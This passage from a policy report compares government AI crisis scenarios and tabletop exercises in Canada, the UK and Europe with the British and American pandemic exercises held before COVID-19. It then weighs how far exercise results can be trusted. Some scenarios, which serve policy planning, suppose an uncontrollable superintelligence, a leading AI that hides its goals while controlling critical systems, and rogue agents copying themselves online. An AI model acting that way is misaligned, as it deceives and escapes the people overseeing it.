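| Precarious Precipice | AI is advanced but short of AGI; users can mostly control it, but society as a whole is vulnerable | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of war |
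| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only superintelligent AI | Cooperate to make sure it serves everyone |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligent AI exists and nobody can control it | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

The organisers favoured extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them. They left out a future with AGI but no superintelligence because they thought AGI would quickly lead to something more powerful once many copies were running at high speed. They think people are highly unlikely to control superintelligence, but they kept two futures in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

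As a result, three of the five scenarios contain superintelligence. The workshop's main finding, that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years, partly reflects this choice of scenarios. CIGI also argues, independently of that choice, that even if the chance of such systems arriving within five years were only 5%, the consequences would be so large that having no plan would be irresponsible. This argument supports writing a plan, but doesn't establish which measures to include or how much to spend on them.

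CIGI divides possible measures into two groups. The no-regrets measures include monitoring AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and keeping stores of essential knowledge that would survive an internet shutdown. The "necessary bets", such as an international agreement that could halt the development of superintelligence, matter mainly if a particular scenario occurs. CIGI argues that a government may have to start on both groups as soon as possible, because AI could advance too suddenly for the government to put the bets in place in time. The conventional approach is to carry out the no-regrets measures first and have the bets ready in case they become necessary.

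Some of the bets conflict. For AI Stall, CIGI suggests removing regulatory obstacles so that people adopt AI quickly. For Precarious Precipice, it suggests international limits on how much of society AI may automate, if they prove necessary. A government cannot fully do both at once. It could encourage adoption now and agree in advance with other countries on the level of automation at which limits would begin, but they would have to negotiate that level while the benefits of adoption were still growing.

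No Canadian law, budget or emergency plan can be traced to the one-day workshop in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office co-hosted it, but the report presents the opinions of its two authors, who note that these are not necessarily shared by the participants or their organisations. The discussion took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Intelligence officials may have taken ideas back to their agencies, but the public has no way to know.

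### The United Kingdom: scenarios as a standing tool

The British government has taken a slower approach, writing scenarios that any department can use when designing policy. The Government Office for Science produced the second set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The office wrote the first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025.

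For the first set, the office consulted more than 70 experts. It began with five important and highly uncertain factors and defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, which gave 32 possible combinations. The team compared every outcome with every other and removed inconsistent combinations, which left 13. Experts voted for the five they considered most varied and informative, and the team wrote a full story for each.

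In 2026, the office kept most of this structure but separated job losses from the adoption of AI, because AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. That made six factors:

- how capable AI becomes;
- who develops the best systems and who can use them;
- whether AI stays under control and safe from misuse;
- how widely people adopt it;
- how many jobs it replaces;
- how well countries cooperate.

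The team rewrote the evidence for each factor, using desk research, expert workshops and peer review. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every factor. For example, Take-Off scores 5 for capability and 1 for both security and global cooperation.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Adoption is cautious, job losses are limited and defences contain most harm |
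| Open Frontier | The same | Open-weight models nearly match the best private ones, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, many new roles appear and allies share safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Two American companies dominate, many office workers lose their jobs and most profits go abroad |
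| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race each other, and the leading AI hides its goals while controlling critical systems |

A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than in 2026, so none of the British scenarios matches the Canadian AI Stall, in which progress stops. The office added Augmented Growth to balance opportunities and risks better.

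### How a department can test a policy

The scenarios leave out anything the British government might do in response to AI. This makes them less realistic, since a government facing mass unemployment would react, but it lets a department add its own policy and consider what difference it would make. The Government Office for Science suggests that departments first work out what each future would mean for their own field and write more detailed versions of the scenarios. They can then check whether a policy would still achieve its aim in each future and how it would need to change. They can also use the scenarios to prepare for sudden shocks and to choose early warning signs.

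Suppose a department plans to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In Slow Burn, AI mainly replaces people in junior and routine roles, so a modest programme might be enough. In Transformation Economy, all cognitive jobs are exposed and only half of the people AI replaces find new work. Tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise, so the programme would need more money just when the government had less. Retraining an accountant for another office job would also help little, because the jobs that remain are mostly in fields such as care, hospitality and construction.

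After testing its policy, the department could keep it but replace the fixed budget with a conditional one. The programme would start small, then receive more money and offer different courses if entry-level hiring fell below a stated level. A cybersecurity team could likewise test a plan that depends on cooperation from a few AI companies. The plan might work in Transformation Economy if the two American companies agreed, but it would fail in Open Frontier, where many developers compete and anyone can download a powerful model.

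The office does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so departments have to judge that themselves. If a policy works in four scenarios but fails in Take-Off, whether to pay for a stronger version depends on how likely Take-Off is and how bad the failure would be. The office also acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used. If laws, high costs or public distrust limited the use of very capable AI, it would replace fewer workers than the scenarios suggest, so departments should also test their policies against that possibility.

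The office says departments across government have used the first set to test policies and that it remains in regular demand. But the office produced the scenarios itself, and it doesn't name a department that used them or a policy that changed. The new set is not a statement of government policy. Its main advantage over a one-day workshop is that a permanent foresight team maintains it and offers to help departments use it.

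### Germany, the Netherlands and France: officials as guests

In the three European exercises about FlowGPT, the fictional AI model that criminals used for cyberattacks, serving officials from three countries outside the UK rehearsed a cabinet meeting. RAND Europe, not the officials' own governments, developed the exercises, working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

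The players debated at length whether the attacks were a crisis. Cyberattacks happen every day, and the players had not agreed on how many would make a national emergency. Shamir and colleagues report that they spent time on this question instead of responding to the attacks. The players wanted to agree on thresholds in advance. A government could write one with little effort, basing it, for example, on the number of hospitals or power companies that have lost essential services.

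The players also had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. Players in Robot Insurgency had much the same problem when they tried to choose which systems to shut down. The two exercises came partly from the same organisation and used the same Day After format, but finding the gap in both is more convincing because the European players were officials from different countries and faced a smaller crisis.

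The state had backed FlowGPT's developer, so ministers who acted against the company would be admitting their own mistake and damaging a national asset. They also had no independent way to judge the model's risks and had to rely on the company's assessment, which might be biased. The players wanted their own technical experts and suggested using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information. But in the scenario, the state had already funded the developer and still knew only what the company chose to share, so money would help only if the contract required disclosure before a crisis began.

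Better cyber defences and clear advice to the public would have helped even in turn 2, when criminals could switch to the rival's open-weight model. The players thought specific, practical information for the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. But it was an open question whether to share intelligence about the threat only within a small group of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries.

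Shamir and colleagues present these priorities for the three countries together, which suggests the needs are not unique to one government but does not show where the countries differed. Officials would need to know those differences before planning a joint response. For instance, acting against a national AI company may be a more immediate worry in France, where the developer Mistral is based, than in a country with no comparable firm.

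No policy change in any of the three countries can be traced to the exercises, but the report appeared only in July 2026, so it is too early to treat this as a failure. The recommendations are specific enough that an outsider could ask each government in a year whether it had set a crisis threshold, reviewed its defences or hired people who can evaluate an AI model.

The results of RAND's broader European work are harder to check. RAND combined observations from 17 games that it ran between October 2025 and February 2026, either in Europe or with European scenarios. The synthesis sets out the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players thought Europe would need to deal with the harmful effects of AI. Some of these powers belong to national governments and others to the European Union, so a recommendation would have to name the institution responsible before anyone could follow it up.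 As with RAND's other syntheses, no government decision can be traced to this one so far.

### Finance ministries plan their own

The next official exercises may come from finance ministries. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, said on 16 October that the G7 group of large economies intends to hold tabletop exercises on AI risks. Katayama linked the plan to the growing digitisation and interconnection of financial services. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok the day before. Officials have not set a date for the exercises.

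Finance is a promising field for acting on an exercise's findings because supervisors already have legal power over banks. If an exercise revealed that several large banks depended on the same AI system and had no backup, their supervisors could require them to arrange one. The American cyber agency, by contrast, can only encourage companies to follow its playbook. The G7 cannot give banks orders, so each country would have to turn shared findings into its own rules. The organisers could make that easier by deciding before the exercise which authority in each country will receive the findings and when it must reply.

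## Did pandemic exercises prepare governments for COVID-19?

No government has yet faced a large AI disaster after rehearsing for one. Pandemic exercises are easier to evaluate, because British and American officials had been holding them for almost two decades when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. A British public inquiry has since traced what happened to many of the lessons.

Researchers who study health emergency exercises have mostly measured whether participants felt more confident or knew more afterwards, and have rarely checked how organisations then performed in a real emergency. A hospital manager could do well in a quiz about the outbreak plan even if the plan relies on beds the hospital doesn't have.

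COVID-19 is one event, and nobody knows how Britain or the United States would have coped without exercises. Countries also differed in wealth, geography and luck. But researchers can compare the problems officials found in advance with those they faced in 2020, and see what the officials did in between.

| Exercise | Organiser | Fictional disease | Main weaknesses exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, June 2001 | Johns Hopkins University and partners | Smallpox, released by attackers | Too little vaccine, no spare hospital capacity, disputes between states and Washington |
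| Alice, February 2016 | UK health officials | MERS, a deadly coronavirus | No plan to expand testing or to quarantine large numbers of people |
| Cygnus, October 2016 | UK government | Severe influenza | Hospitals, social care and mortuaries could not expand fast enough |
| Clade X, May 2018 | Johns Hopkins University and partners | An engineered virus, released by terrorists | Vaccines would take too long to develop |
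| Crimson Contagion, January to August 2019 | US health department | Influenza from China | Nobody was sure who was in charge, and protective equipment would run short |

### The American exercises

In Dark Winter, former senior officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox attack, with former senator Sam Nunn as president. The serving governor of Oklahoma played himself. The players ran short of vaccine as the disease spread from Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania. State and federal leaders argued over who could close borders and airports, order people into isolation or command the National Guard. The designers had made the scenario practically unwinnable, so the players' failure to stop the disease is weak evidence of anything. The arguments about authority are more useful because they reflect how American government divides its powers.

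Within months of Dark Winter, the United States had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. The government had already ordered 40 million doses in 2000, before the exercise, and it placed the much larger order in November 2001, after the 11 September attacks and the anthrax letters, which killed five people. The letters probably did more than the exercise to secure the money, but they don't explain the choice of vaccine, because smallpox vaccine doesn't protect against anthrax. Dark Winter may have influenced that choice by showing officials what a shortage of smallpox vaccine would mean.

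The stockpile was no use against a coronavirus. Spare hospital capacity would have helped a great deal in 2020, but a government can't buy it with a single order.

Clade X, a one-day exercise for about 150 invited guests, simulated the spread of a new disease projected to kill 900 million people. Its organisers urged the United States to develop the ability to produce vaccines for unfamiliar pathogens within months. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, but earlier laboratory research and emergency public money contributed far more to this than Clade X did.

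Crimson Contagion was much larger. The US health department ran it with 12 states, other federal agencies and private organisations. About 30 tourists return from China with a new strain of influenza, and the first American case appears in Chicago. The virus infects 110 million Americans, puts 7.7 million in hospital and kills 586,000. It was a functional exercise, so staff had to respond through their own procedures, and many of these did not work:

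- participants could not tell whether the health department, the disaster agency FEMA or the Department of Homeland Security was leading the response;
- states struggled to request supplies because there was no standard way to do so;
- the country could not make enough masks, ventilators and other equipment;
- the federal government lacked the money for a severe pandemic.

All four problems came back within months. In March 2020, the White House transferred leadership of the ongoing response from the health department to FEMA, and states competed with each other for masks and ventilators. The draft findings date from October 2019, about three months before the first confirmed American case. That was too little time to build factories, but enough to decide which agency was in charge and write a standard request form.

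The designers chose H7N9, a bird flu that had already infected people in China, as the fictional virus. Some people later found it eerie that the virus in the exercise had come from China by air, but the resemblance to COVID-19 came from planning around a known threat. The exercise predicted how agencies would behave much better than it predicted which virus they would face.

### Alice and Cygnus

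In 2019, many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. An index published that year by NTI and Johns Hopkins ranked it second, behind the United States. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had been ill prepared. The inquiry could demand government documents and question officials under oath, so the British exercises are unusually well documented.

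Exercise Alice was a one-day tabletop exercise about MERS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed protective equipment, isolating people in hotels, and the previous year's MERS outbreak in South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people. They agreed on 12 actions, including developing a test that laboratories could scale up, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation at home.

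The health department was supposed to assign each action to someone, but it never did. Its most senior official told the Inquiry that staff had partly completed some of the actions. Nobody wrote the paper on South Korea. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that studying Asian countries sooner might have let it start building testing systems earlier.

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days and involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and prisons. Its scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic affecting up to half the population, with between 200,000 and 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Participants had relied on their memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic instead of using the written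 plans. They also realised that care homes would need a great deal of support if hospitals moved patients into them to free beds.

In March 2020, NHS hospitals discharged thousands of people into care homes, many of them untested. The Irish Times' *UK’s NHS ‘teetered on brink of collapse’ during Covid pandemic, inquiry finds* (2026) reports on a later volume of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, in which its chair, Heather Hallett, found that the health service had entered the pandemic with few beds and many unfilled jobs. Staff did not have enough protective equipment at the start.

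Testing failed too. Scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but there was no system for using it on a large scale, according to the Inquiry's report on testing, as covered in Știrile ProTV's *O ancheta privind pandemia COVID-19 a scos la iveală greșelile guvernului britanic*. Officials gave up community testing and contact tracing in March because they lacked tests, equipment and laboratory capacity, and the virus spread almost unchecked for three months.

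Officials had therefore known about several of the weaknesses that did the most harm. This knowledge did little good because they rehearsed for the wrong disease, did not fix the gaps they found, and kept the results from people who needed them.

### Rehearsing the wrong disease

Britain's only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza. Exercise Cygnus followed that strategy and began in the seventh week of the simulated pandemic, so participants practised managing the consequences of a virus that was already widespread, but not stopping one. No exercise in any part of the UK rehearsed mass testing, compulsory social distancing or a lockdown.

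Exercise Alice did rehearse containing a coronavirus, MERS, but only a small outbreak. Ben Dyson, speaking for the health department at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), accepted that expanding testing was one of the exercise's lessons but said that nothing in its report envisaged testing on the industrial scale that COVID-19 required. MERS is much less infectious than COVID-19, and when Public Health England called an outbreak of a dangerous new disease "large scale", it meant a few hundred cases. Dyson's point is a fair defence of the officials who read the report, but it also shows how strongly a scenario's size can limit what people prepare for.

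An earlier exercise had the same effect, even though officials acted on its findings. In March 2015, they tested whether English hospitals could treat several Ebola patients at once and found serious problems. The health service soon set up a national programme for such diseases, including four new treatment centres for airborne ones, each routinely with two beds. Hallett counts the programme as a success against small outbreaks, but eight beds make no meaningful difference in a pandemic.

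Nobody in the health department or Public Health England asked what would happen if a new disease needed containment, as in Alice, but spread as widely as the influenza in Cygnus. Ministers came close in February 2017, when a committee agreed that officials should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home and look at more radical ways to slow a virus. The officials' work plan two months later included neither idea.

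The choice of disease explains only part of what went wrong. It explains the missing testing system much better than it explains the shortage of masks, because a country needs protective equipment, hospital staff and support for care homes in either an influenza or a coronavirus pandemic.

AI exercises will probably have the same failure, perhaps in a worse form. Pandemic planners had records of many past outbreaks and still prepared for only one kind, while designers of loss-of-control scenarios have hardly any past cases to draw on. If a government rehearses a cyberattack by one company's AI agents, it may end up with a response team only large enough to handle an incident involving one company.

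Organisers can reduce the danger with little effort by varying the story. After the Los Angeles scenario, they could ask what would change if the agents spread slowly and nobody died, or if several unrelated AI systems failed in the same week. Hallett recommends that outside experts from different fields challenge the design of each exercise and ask such questions. Somebody also has to compare the reports, since an exercise on AI-designed viruses and another on rogue agents may together reveal a danger that neither group of players considered.

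### Leaving the gap open

Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after an outbreak of SARS, had already revealed problems with contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. The same subjects came up repeatedly in British exercises until 2016, so officials largely knew what was missing before Cygnus took place.

The government set up a board to act on Cygnus. It began work in March 2017 and was meant to finish in early 2018.

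- **February 2017:** The ministerial committee that had asked for the board met for the last time.
- **August 2017:** A senior official warned that the health department had not committed enough staff or money.
- **April 2018:** Ministers reported that much remained to be done and promised another update in early 2019.
- **November 2018 to November 2019:** The board did not meet.
- **23 January 2020:** The board met again, with COVID-19 already spreading in China.
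- **June 2020:** Fourteen of the 22 lessons were still incomplete.

The board had drafted a pandemic bill, which gave officials a starting point for the emergency law that Parliament passed in March 2020, and had done some of the work on managing large numbers of deaths. It had not finished other tasks, including planning how hospitals and social care would expand. A small team of lawyers can draft a bill, but expanding social care requires money and the cooperation of councils and thousands of private care homes. Governments that hold AI exercises will probably also produce plans, such as the American cyber agency's voluntary AI playbook, more readily than the means to carry them out.

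Officials blamed much of the delay on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work throughout 2019. Hallett accepts that this happened but points out that the programme was already badly late. At least 32 emergencies since 2009 had forced the Cabinet Office to move staff between tasks, so it was normal to postpone preparations for a distant danger.

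Yellowhammer also had some benefits. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that it had made the country "match fit" for COVID-19 because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. It had also increased its stocks of critical medicines and learned more about supply chains. Dowden had an interest in defending the operation, but trained staff and medicines are useful in many kinds of emergency, whereas a plan written for one disease can be useless against another.

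The board also created a harmful sense of security. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, learned about Cygnus and the board and assumed that everything was in hand. "I found that reassuring," he told the Inquiry. A minister who had not heard of any exercise might have asked more questions.

Some countries had closed the same gaps. After its MERS outbreak in 2015, South Korea built up isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Both found and isolated infected people early in 2020. They had learned mainly from outbreaks that frightened the public and embarrassed their governments, which suggests that governments fund preparations more readily after a real event than after an exercise. But swine flu was mild in Britain in 2009, and in Hallett's view that experience lulled governments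 into a false sense of security. A small AI incident that engineers contain within a day could have the same effect.

This second failure applies almost unchanged to AI, because its causes had little to do with disease. An AI programme would compete for the same staff and money, and officials who took part in an exercise would still move to other jobs. Delays could do more damage with AI, because a plan that is two years late may concern systems that companies have already replaced. However, some gaps that AI exercises have exposed are easy to close, such as the missing crisis threshold in RAND's European exercises.

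### Keeping the results secret

The British government withheld the report on Exercise Alice until October 2021, citing national security. England's Local Government Association, which represents councils, learned of the exercise only in 2022, through the Inquiry. The association's chief executive said that knowing about the possible need for quarantine would have changed local planning.

Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which bring together councils, police, hospitals and other services, took part in Cygnus. The association obtained the report only after another organisation went to court in 2020. Private care homes and the Royal College of Nursing were also left out, although participants discussed moving hospital patients into care homes. The people who would have to look after those patients therefore had no chance to object or prepare. Americans learned of Crimson Contagion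 from a newspaper in March 2020, when it was too late to press the government to act.

Hallett suggests that publishing the results might have brought outside pressure to act on them. That is plausible, but publicity is not enough. Johns Hopkins publicised Dark Winter and Clade X, and the United States still had too little equipment and no settled chain of command in 2020. Publishing results helps most when they reach someone who can fix a problem without waiting for ministers, such as a council that can find buildings for quarantine.

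Secrecy is less of a problem for AI exercises while research institutes run most of them, but the case for keeping some findings secret is stronger than it is for pandemic findings such as a shortage of hospital beds. Unlike a virus, a hostile state or a rogue AI agent could exploit a report that lists the power stations nobody can disconnect.

Governments should publish the lessons of an exercise and keep the technical details private. For example, a government could disclose that it cannot shut down certain machines, say which department must fix this and by when, and send the list of machines privately to their operators. Hallett allows an exception for national security, but Exercise Alice shows how broadly officials can apply one, since much of the Alice report concerned ordinary public health questions, such as who should stay at home.

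### Exercise Pegasus

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. She also recommended that the government publish a report within three months of each exercise and an action plan, setting out who must do what, within six months.

Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was the first test of whether Britain had changed. Parallel Parliament (2025) records a ministerial statement that its three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a pandemic. The disease was a new enterovirus from a fictional island. The exercise corrected two of the main faults of Cygnus, because officials rehearsed for a disease other than influenza and started early enough to try to stop it.

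The organisers also paid more attention to local services. Before the main exercise, 17 local resilience forums took part in a tabletop exercise called Solaris. The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reports that the forums complained of inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, and that the organisers planned to use their comments in designing Pegasus. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the minister Baroness Anderson said that each phase involved 6,000 professionals and that 2,000 members of the public had contributed through surveys and focus groups.

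Baroness Finn, an opposition peer, objected that separate exercise days with weeks of rest between them could not reproduce the exhaustion of a real pandemic. Anderson replied that exercises are partly about making sure people know each other and the right procedures exist. That is a reasonable aim, but a health service with good procedures can still run out of staff in the second month.

Publication has been slower than Hallett wanted. Participants finished the first three phases on 5 November 2025, according to *Disease Control*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Dalton, 2025). Counting from that date, the report was due in February 2026. The government instead promised it for winter 2026, after a fourth phase on recovery planned for the summer. Ministers could argue that the exercise does not end until that phase does, but councils and hospitals still have to wait about a year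 for the full findings of the first three.

The early findings fed into a new national strategy, published in March 2026 to replace the 2011 influenza strategy. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists plans for large-scale testing and contact tracing, bigger stocks of testing supplies and a draft law covering many kinds of disease. These plans address some of the gaps that Alice and Cygnus exposed. It is hard to tell how much Pegasus added, because COVID-19 had already made the same needs obvious.

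The strategy sets a 2030 target for improvements in England. It is not "a plan for responding to a pandemic", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government approach to implementing the strategy (England only)*. Officials have been preparing a response plan separately. In the Lords debate, Lord Scriven reported that local forums now understood their roles better but could not afford to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. Anderson pointed to £460 million of extra health funding and said that further questions about money for the forums would have to wait until the government had tested a new protocol with the forums.

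## How far can the results be trusted?

The pandemic exercises exposed real weaknesses, so there is reason to take AI exercises seriously when they reveal that a government lacks a plan or power. But after-action reports also contain predictions about how people would behave, for example that companies would race or that a president's advisers would treat an attack as an act of war. Researchers have tested whether acting out a conflict helps people make such predictions.

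### Can acting out a conflict predict how it ends?

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, wrote up real disputes that participants were unlikely to recognise. In one, hospital nurses had gone on strike because managers offered them a much smaller pay rise than other staff had received. Twenty-two groups of five acted out the negotiation, with two people playing managers, two the union and one a mediator. Eighteen groups reached the same agreement as the real parties.

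Other people read the same material and predicted the result without acting it out. Some were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, and others had no special knowledge. Everyone chose from the same list of possible decisions. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) then added three disputes and reported combined results for eight.

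| Method | Who made the forecasts | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting out the conflict | Mostly students | 105 | 62% |
| Unaided judgement | Mostly students | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists' analysis | 23 experts | 101 | 31% |
| Choosing at random | Nobody | None | 28% |

The result surprised people. Green had asked 77 academics, students, managers and others in advance, and the typical respondent expected game theorists to be right 50% of the time and role-players 40%. More experienced game theorists did no better than less experienced ones.

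Role-play was much more accurate for some disputes than others. It was right 90% of the time about a conflict between Iraq and Syria over river water, but only 29% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists. Relying on a single session was therefore risky, but when Green took the most common outcome from the ten to 22 sessions on each dispute, it was correct for seven of the eight disputes.

Few researchers have tested role-play. In 2005, Green found no comparable studies except his own and those of Scott Armstrong, whose earlier data he had used. In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2002), Armstrong argued that flaws in Green's design had favoured the game theorists, so role-play's real advantage was probably larger. One possible flaw is that the game theorists could skip disputes they found hard. But Armstrong was not a neutral judge of the method, and eight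 disputes are a small sample.

### Why AI crises may be harder to predict

In Green's groups, people with opposing interests had to deal with each other. In a Day After exercise such as Robot Insurgency, everyone advises the same president and has to imagine what the other side will do. In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) tested how well people can do this by asking 27 naval postgraduates and 103 younger students to put themselves in each party's place and predict its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the younger students 33%, little better than chance. When groups acted out the parties' roles, 60% of their forecasts were correct.

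Green's results therefore support games with opposing teams, such as Intelligence Rising, much more than single-team exercises. An American group's prediction of how Beijing would respond to a rogue AI may be no better than a guess. The prediction is more likely to be right if it comes from a game in which another group plays Beijing, provided those players understand Chinese interests.

AI crises differ from Green's disputes in two other ways. His participants chose from a short list of decisions, and for six of the eight disputes the researchers had compiled the list after the conflict ended. Nobody can list every decision a government might make about an AI copying itself across the internet. The parties in Green's disputes were also people or organisations that wanted familiar things, such as money, status and water. Students can imagine being an underpaid nurse, but nobody knows what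 would count as an accurate portrayal of a rogue AI.

In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who systematically analyzed similar past conflicts were right 45% of the time, but few past events resemble a loss of control over AI.

Green tested predictions of decisions, not of their consequences. Role-play should work best for disputes between human parties over a limited set of options, such as a dispute between a government and an AI company over whether to delay a release. Armstrong advises that role-play predicts best when two parties in conflict are responding to a large change, which fits such a dispute well.

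### What four runs can show

Repeating a session helps, but most AI scenarios have been run only a few times. If four groups play the same scenario and all recommend shutting down a network, that is too few to conclude that almost any group would do the same.

That conclusion is weak. If *p* is the true share of groups that would recommend a shutdown, the chance that four groups in a row do so is *p*⁴. Researchers often reject an explanation if it would produce a result as extreme as theirs less than 5% of the time. *p*⁴ equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.47, so four out of four is compatible with a true share as low as 47%, and fewer than half of groups might recommend a shutdown. Ten out of ten is compatible with a share as low as 74%.

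The same reasoning applies to problems that groups miss. If one group in four would notice a certain problem, the chance that no group notices it in *n* runs is 0.75 to the power *n*.

| Runs | If every run agrees, the true share could be as low as | Chance of missing a point that one group in four would raise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 75% |
| 4 (as in Robot Insurgency) | 47% | 32% |
| 6 (as in Two Moonshots) | 61% | 18% |
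| 10 (as in Viral Uplift) | 74% | 6% |
| 30 | 90% | Less than 0.1% |

Even a few runs are therefore fairly useful for finding problems, because a problem has to come up only once. They are much less useful for estimating how common a choice would be. An organiser who wants a list of gaps can stop after about ten runs, but one who wants to claim that nine groups in ten would make a certain choice needs about 30 runs, and the group in every run must make that choice.

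These figures assume that the runs are independent, that every group faces the same scenario and that organisers draw the groups at random from the people they want to know about. Each group counts as one observation because players in the same room influence each other, so Robot Insurgency had 50 players but only four observations.

Hand-picking players violates the assumption of random selection, and running more sessions does not fix this. A hundred sessions with the same kind of player would give a precise estimate of how that kind of player behaves, but a real cabinet could behave differently.

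The calculation also assumes that the organisers chose the question beforehand. If analysts search their notes for anything that all four groups had in common, they will find some matches by chance alone. For example, if the notes cover 40 points and each has an even chance of coming up in any session, two or three will probably appear in all four.

### How a story becomes a finding

Larger numbers do not help if the script determines the players' conclusions in advance. Epstein suggests a "survivability audit", in which designers show before the first run that players could reach a different outcome. He proposes it for tests of AI systems, but it would suit an AI crisis exercise equally well. Dark Winter, which its designers made practically unwinnable, would probably have failed it.

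A story can also make an event seem more likely than it is. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to expect one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a related error among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations between Washington and Moscow would then be broken off. Another group estimated the probability of such a break for any reason. The first group's estimates were higher. That cannot be right, because a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion, but the added detail made the story more convincing.

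A crisis scenario consists almost entirely of such details. Organisers could measure the effect by asking players to estimate the risk privately before the session, immediately afterwards and again some months later. If the estimates rise even though players have heard only fiction, the organisers should warn them. Giving each group two scenarios with different causes and endings might also stop a single story from dominating.

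Players who have to work together may agree too readily, especially if a senior official speaks first. After-action reports for AI exercises rarely record who changed their mind or why, so the size of this problem is unknown. Players could write down their advice before and after the discussion. Agreement in the first set of advice would deserve much more weight than agreement that appeared only after a senior official had spoken.

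Organisers then decide which results to believe. In 1999, the New Zealand power company Contact Energy had its executives play the managers of rival generators in simulated electricity trading. The executives' behaviour in the role-play contradicted their beliefs about the market, so they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the role-play had correctly predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is a single anecdote, and managers have less reason to tell a researcher about role-plays that were wrong.

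Funders and hosts have interests too, such as CEPI's interest in fast vaccines. When the same team writes the script, runs the session and interprets the notes, nobody is well placed to notice the team's habits.

An outside observer could read the transcripts and list the findings without seeing the organisers' list. Epstein recommends that someone who did not write the scoring rules audit the record of decisions. He also cites a British military handbook that calls for confidence statements on results and rotating adjudicators. A report could similarly state how many groups support each conclusion and whether players raised it or analysts inferred it.

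The easiest remedy is for organisers to write down what they expect before anyone plays. Epstein did this for his study of AI judges, then scored each prediction. If every expectation came true in a crisis exercise, that would suggest that the script had steered the players or that the organisers had learned little. Few AI exercises now produce anything that later events could prove wrong, so organisers could also publish predictions about the real world, such as how long a government will take to identify the source of the next large AI-enabled attack.

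### Turning an exercise into an experiment

In an experimental wargame, researchers give groups different versions of the same crisis and compare their choices. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues ran one with 214 people from universities, government, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The participants worked in 48 teams, each advising an American president about a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan.

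In the first move, the teams set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as highly accurate and its crew as well trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon whatever the team had advised, and it misfired, causing Chinese casualties. The researchers then randomly told teams either that China wanted to escalate or that it wanted to preserve the status quo. As in RAND's scripts, the teams' choices in the first move did not change the second, so every team faced a comparable crisis.

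China's attitude changed what the teams did, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. With only 48 teams, the exercise could have missed a modest effect. Still, an ordinary exercise could not have produced either result, because every group would have heard the same description of the weapon.

Random assignment also makes hand-picked players less of a problem. If the organisers assign players at random to different versions of the exercise, a difference in results probably comes from the versions and not from who played them, though the same difference may not appear among people outside the group.

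RAND's idea of rerunning Robot Insurgency with faster attribution could become an experiment of this kind, but it would need many sessions, since even eight could detect only a very large benefit. Suppose four teams can quickly identify the attacker and four cannot. If all four informed teams avoid threatening China and none of the uninformed teams does, a split that complete would occur by chance only once in 70 times. But if one uninformed team also avoids a threat, a split at least that favourable to faster attribution would occur by chance once in 14 times, which most researchers would not find convincing.

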